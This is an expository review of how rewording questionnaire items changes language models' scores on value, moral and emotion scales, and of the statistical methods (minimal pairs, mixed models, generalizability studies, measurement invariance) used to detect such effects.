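# Wording effects in questionnaires that measure the values and emotional reactions of language models

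## Value and emotion questionnaires and what a wording effect is

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and computer scientists have given these models questionnaires from human psychology and reported the scores as the models' personality, values, morals or emotional reactions. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes with tests.

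An item is one statement or question that a respondent answers on a fixed scale. A construct is the attribute that a set of items is meant to measure, such as benevolence or guilt. When Ye and colleagues apply the term "construct" to a language model, they mean a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about a psychological state behind it.

Psychologists chose the wording of each questionnaire item and tested it on people. A language model might answer differently if an item were reworded, in which case its score would depend on the wording as well as on the model. Researchers have documented such wording effects in human surveys since the 1940s. Most rewording experiments on language models have used personality tests, political questions or moral dilemmas, and few have used questionnaires on values and emotions.

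### The questionnaires

Many studies of language models' values use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together in the same person, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. Each PVQ item describes an imaginary person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* contains three versions, with 21, 40 and 57 items.

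The revised PVQ (PVQ-RR) has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave it to six models. One hedonism item reads "It is important to him to have a good time", and a second form of the questionnaire replaces "him" with "her". The options run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

The 40-item version covers ten broader values, and its items are longer. In the copy that the company Carepatron distributes, a hedonism item reads "Enjoying life's pleasures is important to him. He likes to spoil himself." This item is double-barrelled. It makes two claims but allows one answer, so a respondent who enjoys life without spoiling himself has no accurate option. The 21-item version has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national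 survey, has used this version as its Human Values Scale, and the documentation of its core questionnaire has a separate section on variation in the wording of the value items (European Social Survey, 2023). From its twelfth round, in 2025–26, the survey uses a new scale with fewer and shorter items.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on a theory that traces moral judgement to a handful of basic concerns, or foundations. The first version has 30 items for five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how much a consideration, such as whether someone is in emotional pain, matters to their moral judgements. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements on a six-point scale. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) gives "Respect for authority is something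 all children need to learn" as an example for authority. The second version, MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality and has 36 items, six for each of its six foundations. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) lists all 36. One loyalty item is "Everyone should love their own community", and the five response options run from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well".

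Both versions contain evaluative terms, which are words that express approval or disapproval. The first version includes the item "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural" and another that describes unequal inheritance as "morally wrong". The MFQ-2 does not use "moral" or "wrong", but four of its items use "virtue" or "virtues": two for care, one for authority and one for purity. If that word by itself makes agreement more likely, it raises scores on two of the six care items and on none of the equality items.

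The simplest instrument for emotions is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). It lists ten words for positive feelings, such as "inspired", and ten for negative feelings, such as "upset", and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they feel each. *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare models' responses before and after asking them to imagine an unpleasant situation. The paper also used eight scales that measure an emotion less directly, including the Guilt and Shame Proneness scale (GASP). The GASP has 16 items in four groups: feeling bad about what one did, wanting to repair it, feeling bad about oneself, and wanting to withdraw. Each item describes a short scenario. In one, a shopper receives too much change and keeps it, and respondents rate how likely they would be to feel uncomfortable.

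These formats differ greatly in how much room they leave for rewording. A researcher can do little to a PANAS item except replace one feeling word with another, but can change the setting, the act or the reaction in a GASP item. The instruments also don't divide cleanly into value and emotion questionnaires. The MFQ-2 counts "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country" towards loyalty, although the item is worded as a report of a feeling.

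### From an item to a value profile

According to Ye and colleagues, researchers usually keep the wording of the human item and reformat it as a prompt, the text that a user sends to a model. The prompt contains an instruction, one or more items, and the answer options, and the model returns one option per item. Some researchers record the option the model writes, while others record the probability it assigns to each option before it writes anything.

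Studies differ a good deal in how they prompt the models. Rozen and colleagues sent all 57 items in one prompt and told each model to rate from 1 to 6 how much the person in each description was like it, without explaining its reasoning. Aksoy presented each MFQ-2 item as a prompt and repeated the questionnaire 100 times per model and language. Aksoy also barred apologies, disclaimers, negative sentences about the subject of the item, and a list of words that included "cannot" and "important". Huang and colleagues told the model to reply only in numbers from 1 to 5 and shuffled the items between runs. When all the items share one prompt, a model's answer to one item can depend on its earlier answers, so changing a word in one item may also change the answers to others.

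Construct scores are simple averages or sums. A PVQ-RR value score is the mean of three answers, an MFQ-2 foundation score is the mean of six, and each half of the PANAS is scored as a sum between 10 and 50. Scores are easy to misread because the response scale can run in either direction. In the coding that the German social science institute GESIS gives for the 21-item PVQ, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", the reverse of the coding in Rozen and colleagues' prompt. A model that tends to choose high numbers would therefore appear to embrace every value under Rozen and colleagues' coding and reject every value under the GESIS coding.

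For the PVQ, researchers usually take one more step, which is centring. They take the respondent's mean over all the items and subtract it from each value score:

centred score of a value = mean of its three answers − mean of all 57 answers

For a language model, the respondent is a single session. Suppose that a model's 57 answers average 4.2 and that it answers the three items on caring for close others with 5, 6 and 5. Its raw score for that value is 5.33 and its centred score is 1.13. The order and relative size of the 19 centred scores make up the value profile. Researchers centre the scores because some people give higher ratings overall than others, while the theory concerns priorities among values. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which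 should not.

Centring removes some wording effects but not others. If new words raise every answer by one point, the overall mean also rises by one point and the centred scores do not change. If new words raise the answer to only one item, the value that item belongs to gains 1/3 of a point and the overall mean gains 1/57, so that value's centred score rises by about 0.32 and the other 18 each fall by about 0.02. For comparison, Rozen and colleagues compared their models with a sample of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, in which the average centred score is 0.79 for caring for close others, 0.32 for societal security, and −1.40 for power (dominance over others). The highest-ranked values have similar scores, so for a respondent with exactly these average scores, one extra point on one societal security item would move that value from seventh place to third.

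Aksoy reported the MFQ-2 foundations as plain means. In English, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, averaged 4.90 out of 5 for care and 2.79 for equality. These means include any general tendency to agree, which is hard to remove because agreement raises the score on all 36 MFQ-2 items. The care mean also has almost no room to rise, so a word that made care items more attractive would barely change it.

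### What counts as a wording effect

A wording effect is a change in the answer that follows from a change in an item's words, where the researcher meant the new words to leave the construct as it was. Write *w* for the original words, *w′* for the new ones, and *c* for everything else in the prompt. The effect is then

Δ = average answer to (*w′*, *c*) − average answer to (*w*, *c*),

with the averages taken over repeated runs. The cleanest comparison is a minimal pair, two versions of an item that differ in one word or feature only.

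The two versions of the MFQ contain something close to one. Compassion for the suffering is "the most crucial virtue" in an item from the first version and "one of the most crucial virtues" in its successor. The second claim is weaker and should be easier to accept. But comparing published scores would not isolate the effect of those words, because respondents rate their agreement with the first item on a six-point scale and how well the second describes them on a five-point scale. To measure Δ, a researcher would have to present both sentences with the same instruction and response options.

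Several other influences on a model's answer fall under *c* or under chance, and they can be large. One is the persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. Rozen and colleagues plotted how the 19 values correlate across sessions and measured the distance between each model's plot and the human one, where 0 would be a perfect match. With a bare instruction, the distance for OpenAI's GPT-4 was 0.92. When the instruction told it to answer as a person with a given value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", the distance fell to 0.23, although the wording of the items stayed the same. Instructions without a persona can also affect answers, and Aksoy's rule against negative sentences might well push them upwards. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which reordering the answer options shifted answers systematically.

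Scores also vary because of random sampling. Language models usually draw each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. In Aksoy's English data, the purity score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had a standard deviation of 0.41 over 100 repetitions of identical items, so a difference of that size between two wordings, each tried once, would not be evidence of a wording effect. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the top answer to every care item in French in all 100 repetitions.

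Translation changes every word of an item at once and brings in what a model has learned from texts in the other language. GPT-4o-mini's care score, for example, was 4.90 in English and 3.92 in Arabic. Such differences are interesting in themselves, but they don't show which words caused them, and they fall outside the definition of a wording effect.

Four kinds of rewording remain. The new versions in the table are illustrations and come from no published study.

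| Kind of change | Existing item | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Added evaluative term | It is important to him to take care of people he is close to. | It is morally important to him to take care of people he is close to. |
| Double-barrelled item reduced to one claim | Enjoying life's pleasures is important to him. He likes to spoil himself. | Enjoying life's pleasures is important to him. |
| Synonym or paraphrase | It is important to him to have a good time. | It is important to him to enjoy himself. |
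| Reversed statement | It is important to him never to annoy anyone. | He does not mind annoying people. |

In each row, it is debatable whether the construct stays the same. The word "morally" excludes a person who cares for his family because he wants to and doesn't regard it as a moral matter. "A good time" suggests company more than "enjoy himself" does. To compare the reversed statement with the original on a six-point scale, the researcher first replaces each answer *x* to the reversal with 7 − *x*, so that a high number again means more conformity. A respondent who attends to the content might give 5 to the original and 2 to the reversal, which converts to a matching 5. One who gives 5 to both ends up with 5 and 2, and looks like a conformist on one item and a nonconformist on the other.

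Researchers disagree on whether to reword questionnaire items at all. Some groups had paraphrased them because the originals may be in a model's training data and the model may repeat what it was trained on. Huang and colleagues kept the original wording, arguing that a new one could undermine a scale's reliability (how closely its scores agree across repetitions, items or versions) and validity (how well it measures what it should). This objection is weaker for language models than for people, because psychologists validated those exact sentences on human samples, which does not guarantee that they are valid for a model. Keeping the wording fixed also prevents researchers from finding out how much the score depends on it.

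### Precedents in surveys of people

Donald Rugg reported the classic case of a wording effect in 1941, in *Experiments in Wording Questions: II*. In one sample of Americans, 46 percent said yes when asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. In a comparable sample, 62 percent said no when asked whether the United States should allow them. Forbidding the speeches and not allowing them are the same policy, but among people with an opinion, 54 percent favoured a ban under the first wording and 75 percent under the second.

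The second precedent comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. From 1984 to 1986, randomly assigned groups of respondents answered questions that used different names for the same area of public spending. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989), Kenneth Rasinski found that 20 to 25 percent of those asked about "welfare" thought the country spent too little on it, compared with 63 to 65 percent of those asked about "assistance to the poor".

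The two gaps probably have different causes. Tom W. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, argued that "welfare" brings to mind waste and bureaucracy in a way that "the poor" does not. If so, respondents sincerely answered two somewhat different questions. Rugg asked about the same speeches in both wordings, but "forbid" is harsher than "not allow", and a person with mild objections can decline both to forbid the speeches and to allow them. Here the wording may change how people turn their opinion into a yes or a no without changing the opinion itself.

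Both experiments asked about political opinions and offered two or three answers. They show that a few words can move a result by twenty or even forty percentage points in people, but not how much a word would move a six-point value item, in people or in models. Models have a practical advantage as subjects because the same model can answer both versions of a question in separate sessions and carry nothing over. Rugg needed two samples because a person who has answered the "forbid" question will remember it when the "allow" question comes.

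Ye and colleagues report that in personality tests with fixed options, models often answer the items within a scale very consistently, but their scores frequently shift when the form of the prompt changes. A model can therefore appear to have a stable personality under one wording and a different personality under another, which makes it unclear what the score measures.

Researchers interpret wording effects in three broad ways. The first view is that the model has fairly stable dispositions and wording adds noise around them, so an average over enough wordings describes the model. The second is that the model recognises what an item is meant to measure from words such as "virtue" or "guilt" and answers to suit, often in the way that makes a respondent look good. The third is that the answers come largely from habits with the response scale, such as a preference for agreement, high numbers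 or a particular label, and would be much the same if the items said something else.

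## How a wording effect is detected and measured

The simplest test compares one model's answers to two versions of one item, and can show that the rewording changed the answer. To claim that the same rewording would change answers to other items or in other models, a researcher needs a sample of items and models. To compare a model with people, the researcher also needs evidence that the items measure the same thing in the model and in people.

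### Minimal pairs and equivalent versions

If the rest of the prompt stays constant, any difference beyond chance between a model's answers to the two versions in a minimal pair must come from the changed words. The hard part is writing a second version that means the same as the first.

Researchers usually have software draft the reworded items. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models the first version of the MFQ together with scales of sexism and racism. OpenAI's GPT-5 rephrased each item, and two researchers then adjusted the results by hand. For *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues had a large model write 100 paraphrases of every personality item, and two team members checked and improved them. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language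 Models* (2026) machine-translated its political questionnaire into German and back.

All three methods produce paraphrases, in which several words can change at once. Tosato and colleagues, for example, paraphrase "Is talkative" as "Has a lot to say", which could also describe someone who keeps quiet. A shift in the score then shows that the wording matters, but not which word caused the shift. A stricter rule allows only one word to change, and only to a dictionary synonym. Any shift can then be traced to that word, but dictionary synonyms can differ in force, and the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in Rugg's surveys shows how much that can matter.

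Researchers can also screen paraphrases by embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar uses get similar numbers. The researcher keeps only paraphrases whose embeddings are close to that of the original. This is practical for thousands of sentences, but closeness reflects shared topic and vocabulary as well as meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that most language models have treated the opposites "good" and "bad" as very similar. This is a serious weakness when an item's meaning depends on an evaluative term.

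In their own experiment, they changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. In one scenario a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and in the altered version "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. In another, a person closes a lift door on an elderly neighbour. When the neighbour became an elderly mosquito, people's average rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's from −3.47 to −3.28. The model's rating did change more in some cases. When "broke the hand" of a wounded combatant became "took the hand", it rose slightly more than the human rating.

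Schröder and colleagues used moral dilemmas, so their numbers don't carry over directly to value items, but their work exposes an ambiguity in every minimal pair. A model that gives the same answer to two equivalent versions may have treated them as equivalent, or it may have missed the difference in wording. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by including some pairs whose meanings differ, because the answers within those pairs should differ too.

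The most direct way to check whether two wordings are equivalent is to ask human raters. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) had a model rewrite requests for advice in several prescribed ways, some that preserved the decision and others that altered its context. Raters classified a sample of the rewrites, and their majority verdict matched the intended type for 23 of 24.

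Jung and colleagues had 150 Americans answer both the original and the reworded questionnaires. For each person and each model, they calculated the share of answers that stayed the same. They counted a model as unreliable if its share fell below the usual cut-off for outliers among the people, the first quartile minus 1.5 times the interquartile range. A few models fell below the cut-off on the racism scale, but none did on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). The MFQ result is one of the few on rewording a questionnaire about moral values. For emotions, Jung and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues, which gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire with alternate forms and shuffled answer options and judged its reliability acceptable in six.

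The human comparison is valuable because even careful paraphrases change some people's answers. Its cut-off is lenient, though, since it flags only models that are less consistent than nearly all people. The share of unchanged answers also doesn't show whether the other answers rose or fell. If a fifth of the answers change, the share is the same whether they all rise, which raises the scale mean, or half rise and half fall, which may leave the mean unchanged.

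Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Unsampled Truth* that no check can prove that two sentences are equivalent. They therefore count prompts as equivalent if researchers might realistically have chosen any of them. This standard is sensible for studying wording effects, because if two competent researchers could have written the item differently and reported different scores, the score depends on an arbitrary choice.

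### Why repeated runs are not respondents

Because a model's answers vary by chance, researchers ask each version of a question repeatedly and compare the average answers. Vardi and Sedoc check separately whether a model repeats its answer to an unchanged prompt and whether it gives the same answer to an equivalent rewording. A model can answer an unchanged prompt consistently and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded.

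A hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 respondents, because people have different histories, while the runs use the same trained network and differ only in the random draw of words. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire 50 times under each condition. For 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 scores were identical, so those 50 runs gave no more information about the item than one run would have.

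In one experiment in *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) collected 2,750 completed questionnaires per model, varying the random seed and the name of the person the model was to play. They reported 99 percent confidence intervals, which reflect uncertainty over those names and random draws but not over wording, because every run used the same items.

Suppose an answer has a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs. After 10,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is below 0.006, so a shift of 0.02 is statistically significant. The shift would be real for that model and that item, but it would not be evidence that adding the word "moral" to a question raises answers in general. For that claim, the sample consists of the items and models tested. A study that runs three items on two models 100 times each still has a sample of only three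 items and two models, and more runs would not enlarge it.

### Crossed designs and the mixed model

A minimal pair measures the effect of a wording under only one instruction, one order of options and one set of labels. A crossed design combines every wording with every level of the other features, so a researcher can see whether the effect holds when those features change. In 2023, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* divided the prompt into five factors: the instruction, the items, the language, the labels of the options and their order.

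Jung and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Reversing the answer options changed far more answers than rewording did, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism scale after the reversal. Separate tests can't show whether rewording would have mattered more with the options reversed. Testing that requires combining both changes in the same experiment.

Schwager and colleagues ran a fully crossed experiment with two personality questionnaires and 13 small open models. They used five personas, five wordings of each persona, five instructions, five wordings of each item and five sets of option labels, such as 1–5 or A–E, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per model and item. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the five options. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the amount of probability that would have to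 move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of scale steps it would move. For example, moving half the probability from 3 to 4 gives a distance of 0.5.

Only the personas were supposed to change the answer. The researchers calculated the share of variation that each component explained and combined the shares:

artifact share = (persona wording + instruction + item wording + labels) / (the same four + persona)

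If the four irrelevant components explain 30 percent of the variation and the persona 20 percent, the artifact share is 0.6. The share exceeded 0.5 for some items even in the largest models, which had 14 billion parameters. In most models, instructions and labels shifted the answers more than item wording did. A low share can also result from a model's failure to process some components, which is why the smallest Llama model barely responded to them.

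These results come from personality items and small models, and the personas may have contained little information about the traits. The calculation also leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one component depends on another. The researchers attribute large parts of the unexplained variation to these interactions.

A mixed model estimates interactions directly. Write *y* for the answer of model *m* to item *i* in wording *w* on run *r*:

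*y*ₘᵢwᵣ = μ + Mₘ + Iᵢ + W_w + (M×W)ₘw + (I×W)ᵢw + error

Here μ is the overall mean. M is how far a model's answers generally lie above or below that mean, and I is the same measure for an item. W is the average effect of the wording. M×W, the model-by-wording interaction, is the extra effect a wording has in one model compared with others, and I×W is its extra effect on one item. Option order and labels are further terms, and each has its own interaction with wording. The analysis is called "mixed" because the researcher estimates a separate effect for each wording under study, but treats the items as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much they vary.

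An invented example shows why the interaction matters. Two models answer an item in its original and reworded form.

| | Original | Reworded | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| Model B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 4.5 | +0.3 |

The mean shift is 0.3, but model A rose by 0.6 and model B did not change. The interaction is the difference between the two shifts, 0.6 − 0.0 = 0.6. Model B scores 0.4 higher on the original item and model A scores 0.2 higher on the reworded item, so rewording reverses their order. If both models had risen by 0.3, the mean shift would have been the same, but model B would still have scored higher. A study that reports only the average effect of rewording therefore omits information readers need to rank the models.

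Average answers to two wordings can correlate highly across all items even when one model's result changes a lot. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared official and paraphrased versions of 62 political items and found that average answers correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. But the gap between GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages was 2.125 with the official questionnaire and −0.031 with the paraphrased one.

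The mixed model needs several items in each wording, because with a single item it can't separate the language model's reaction to the wording from a quirk of that item. It also treats the steps of the scale as equal unless the researcher chooses an ordinal version. The scale's upper limit can create an interaction by itself, because a word that raises a middling score can barely raise one already near the top, such as GPT-4o-mini's score for care.

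### Variance components and generalizability studies

To find out whether a score would hold under any reasonable rewording, a researcher needs to treat the wordings themselves as a sample. Generalizability theory does this. It splits the variance of the scores into components and calls each condition that could have been different, such as the wording, a facet. The textbook design, which *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies to essay grading, crosses persons, tasks and raters. It yields seven components: one for each of these three factors, one for each pair of factors, and one for the combination of all three together with leftover noise. In a questionnaire for language models, models replace persons, items replace tasks, and wordings replace raters.

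The variance components come from an analysis of variance. In the example with models A and B, the mean square for models is 0.01 and the mean square for the interaction is 0.09. The estimated variance between models is the first minus the second, divided by the number of wordings, or (0.01 − 0.09)/2 = −0.04. A variance can't be negative, so analysts set such an estimate to zero. With these data, the design can't distinguish stable differences between the models from their reactions to the wording.

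With more data, the researcher can calculate a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

G = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MW/n_W + σ²_MI/n_I + σ²_rest/(n_W·n_I))

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and three error terms. These are the model-by-wording variance divided by the number of wordings, the model-by-item variance divided by the number of items, and the remaining variance divided by the product of the two numbers. In an invented example, the variance is 0.10 for models, 0.10 for model-by-wording and 0.06 for each of the other two. A scale of six items in one wording then has G = 0.45. Doubling the number of items raises G to 0.48. Repeating the same six items in the same wording could also raise it to at most 0.48, because repetition can remove only the remaining variance. Using four wordings of the six items raises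 G to 0.73.

Such calculations are called decision studies because researchers use them to decide where to spend effort. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses one to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

The coefficient above is relative and concerns the order of the models, so a wording that raised every model's score by 0.3 would leave it unchanged. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats three styles of prompt as a sample of the styles in common use, also calculates an absolute coefficient. Its error term includes all the components, so a uniform rise counts as error. The relative coefficient is enough for ranking models, but claiming that a model scores 4.6 for care requires the absolute one.

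Generalizability studies assume that the chosen wordings resemble the others researchers might have used. Five paraphrases from one model, all in the same style, may understate the real variety. The standard estimates also require complete data. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) traced most of the difference between models' preferences to the prompt format, but had to drop three of eight models because too many of their answers were unusable. Hung also ran the same calculation on simulated data with no format effect, to see how large a share chance alone could produce.

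### Differential item functioning

A shift in responses to one item could mean that the respondents differ on the construct or that the item works differently for them. Differential item functioning analysis separates these possibilities by comparing respondents who have the same level of the construct.

To test whether the word "virtue" affects answers to MFQ-2 care items, a researcher could match people and models on the four care items without the word, then compare their answers to a fifth that contains it. Suppose that among respondents who average 4.0 on the four matching items, people give the "virtue" item 4.0 on average and models give it 4.6. Greater care can't explain the gap, because the two groups were matched on care. Something about the item, quite possibly the word, leads models to answer higher.

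Researchers use a regression that predicts the item answer from the matching score, the group, and the product of the two. A group effect alone means that the item is easier for one group to endorse by the same amount at every score, while an effect of the product means that the size of the gap depends on the score. To compare wordings instead of groups, researchers can use the same method but give half of the respondents the original item and half the new one, with all other items unchanged.

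The matching items must be free of the effect under study, or the researcher will match people and models who are not equal on the trait being measured. This is hard to ensure when a response bias affects the whole questionnaire. Each group also needs many respondents, and the groups' scores must overlap. The PVQ-RR measures each value with only three items, so testing one leaves two for matching, and few people can be matched with models whose scores cluster near the top of the scale.

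### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance extends the comparison from one item to the whole questionnaire. It rests on the factor model, which relates the answer *X* on item *i* to the respondent's standing ξ on the construct:

*X*ᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept τ is the expected answer when ξ is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one, and ε is noise. Under the strict definition in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), the distribution of answers at any given ξ must be the same for every group of respondents.

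Researchers test weaker conditions in steps. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same constructs in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings and allows researchers to compare how the constructs relate to other variables. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Without it, a difference between the groups' average scores may come from the items.

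Suppose an item has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8. A respondent whose level of the construct is ξ = 1 gives 3.8 on average. If a new wording raises the intercept to 3.4, the same respondent gives 4.2, and a researcher who still uses the old intercept will estimate ξ as 1.5. If the new wording also halves the loading to 0.4, both versions give 3.8 at ξ = 1, and the wording effect seems to be zero. But the new version scores 0.4 higher at ξ = 0 and 0.4 lower at ξ = 2. An average over respondents could miss this change, although the item has become a much weaker measure of the construct.

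Sühr and colleagues argue that a questionnaire must show measurement invariance between people and models before their scores can be compared. Psychologists estimated each questionnaire's loadings and intercepts from human answers, and a model's answers may not follow the same equation. Similar averages don't show that they do. In one reference sample, human averages on five personality traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so a respondent who answers 3 to every item scores within 0.66 points of the human average on all five.

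Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings can be useful for benchmarks, where the order of models is often stable, even if the test measures no human trait. This supports ranking models on a shared test, but not the claim that a model values benevolence more than the average person does. Measuring a wording effect within one model, such as the shift from 4.0 to 4.6 in model A, doesn't require measurement invariance, because both scores come from the same model and the comparison doesn't depend on what they measure.

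The available tests of invariance mostly concern personality. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real individuals and asked them to answer as those individuals would. On one inventory, items grouped at least partly as expected in many comparisons with people, but no comparison showed equal loadings, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families and did not find the five separate traits of the human inventory, as four of them correlated at 0.92 or more. For values, Jung and colleagues cite one study that found similarly poor validity.

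All these methods need respondents who differ from one another, and it isn't clear what a sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues point to a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. In Zierahn and colleagues' data, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If 244 models come in families of about five and the scores within a family correlate at 0.8 (an assumed figure), they provide roughly as much information as 58 unrelated models. By comparison, a factor model of the PVQ-RR has 342 quantities to estimate: 57 loadings, 57 intercepts, 57 noise variances and 171 correlations among the 19 values.

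Researchers can create more variety by assigning personas, as Zhang and Ma in effect did. The result then depends on which personas they choose. It also reflects the range of people a model can imitate, which may have little to do with the answers the model gives without a persona.

### Why a high Cronbach's alpha is not enough

Psychologists often report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a scale is reliable. For *k* items,

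alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. It depends only on differences between respondents. Suppose the word "virtue" raises every respondent's score by 0.6 on two of the six care items. The care mean rises by 0.2, but alpha stays the same because no variance changes.

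A response bias can even raise alpha. If some models agree with everything more readily than others, their answers to all forward-keyed items rise together, and alpha increases regardless of the items' content. Ye and colleagues report that models can look very consistent within a scale while their scores shift with the prompt, and this bias may be one reason. Jung and colleagues left alpha and factor analysis out of their study because both require a properly constructed sample of individuals. Alpha computed over repeated runs of one model would describe random draws, and it is undefined if the total score never varies.

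| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | Did this change of words alter this model's answer? | Two equivalent versions, an identical prompt and repeated runs |
| Crossed design with a mixed model | Does the effect hold across items, models, option orders and labels? | Several items and models, with every combination of features |
| Generalizability study | How well would the score hold up under other reasonable wordings, and how many are enough? | A representative set of wordings and nearly complete answers |
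| Differential item functioning | Do respondents with equal standing on the construct answer this item differently? | Unaffected matching items and many respondents with overlapping scores |
| Measurement invariance | Do the items relate to the construct in the same way in people and models, or in two versions? | A large sample of distinct respondents in each group |
| Cronbach's alpha | Do answers to the items of one version rise and fall together? | A sample of respondents who differ from one another |

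## The view that wording adds noise and the scores describe the model

Psychologists usually treat a test answer as a true level plus error. The first view of wording effects applies this idea to language models. A model's answer to one wording of an item is then

answer = *T* + *B* + *w* + *e*

*T* is the model's disposition, such as how highly it rates benevolence. The term *w* is the effect of one particular wording, *e* is random variation between runs, and *B* is any influence that all the wordings share. Averaging over wordings does not reduce *B*, but on this view *B* is small and wordings raise the score about as often as they lower it, so an average over many wordings comes close to *T*. If the wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a score from one wording will typically be off by about 0.4, and an average over 16 independently written wordings by about 0.1.

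The view is most plausible for capable models. Their training data contain many phrasings of the same thought, and they would be of little use if their advice changed whenever a user wrote "inexpensive" instead of "cheap". People's answers also change with wording. Respondents in Rugg's surveys answered differently depending on whether the question said "forbid" or "not allow", but they could still have had opinions about free speech. A wording effect alone therefore can't rule out that a person or a model has a stable disposition.

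### The psychometric defence

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough psychometric case for reliable and valid model scores. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge.

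The researchers gave 18 models two personality inventories that measure the same five traits with different sentences. One has 300 items and the other has 44. Each prompt told the model to answer in line with one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes". The phrase that introduced the item and the wording of the response options each came in five versions. The researchers treated each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) as a respondent.

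The results depended heavily on training. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, had average reliability coefficients in the mid to high 0.90s. PaLM 62B, a model of the same size without that training, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. Scores for the same trait on the two inventories had an average correlation of 0.87 for Flan-PaLM 62B and 0.05 for PaLM 62B. The highest average correlation was 0.90, for Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

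These correlations are the closest the study comes to testing the effect of rewording. If a model's extraversion score depended on the exact sentences, two inventories with different sentences should not agree so well. The study also used value and emotion questionnaires. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated with achievement (0.74), conformity (0.73) and security (0.59) on the PVQ-RR, three values that conscientious people also tend to hold. In most instruction-tuned models, extraversion correlated with positive feelings on the PANAS.

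But Serapio-García and colleagues kept every item in its original words. Their reliability coefficients show that answers to different items rise and fall together as the rest of the prompt changes. A model told to answer as someone who works in an animal shelter may well give kinder answers on both inventories. That would be a consistent reaction to the description, but it wouldn't show how the model answers without one.

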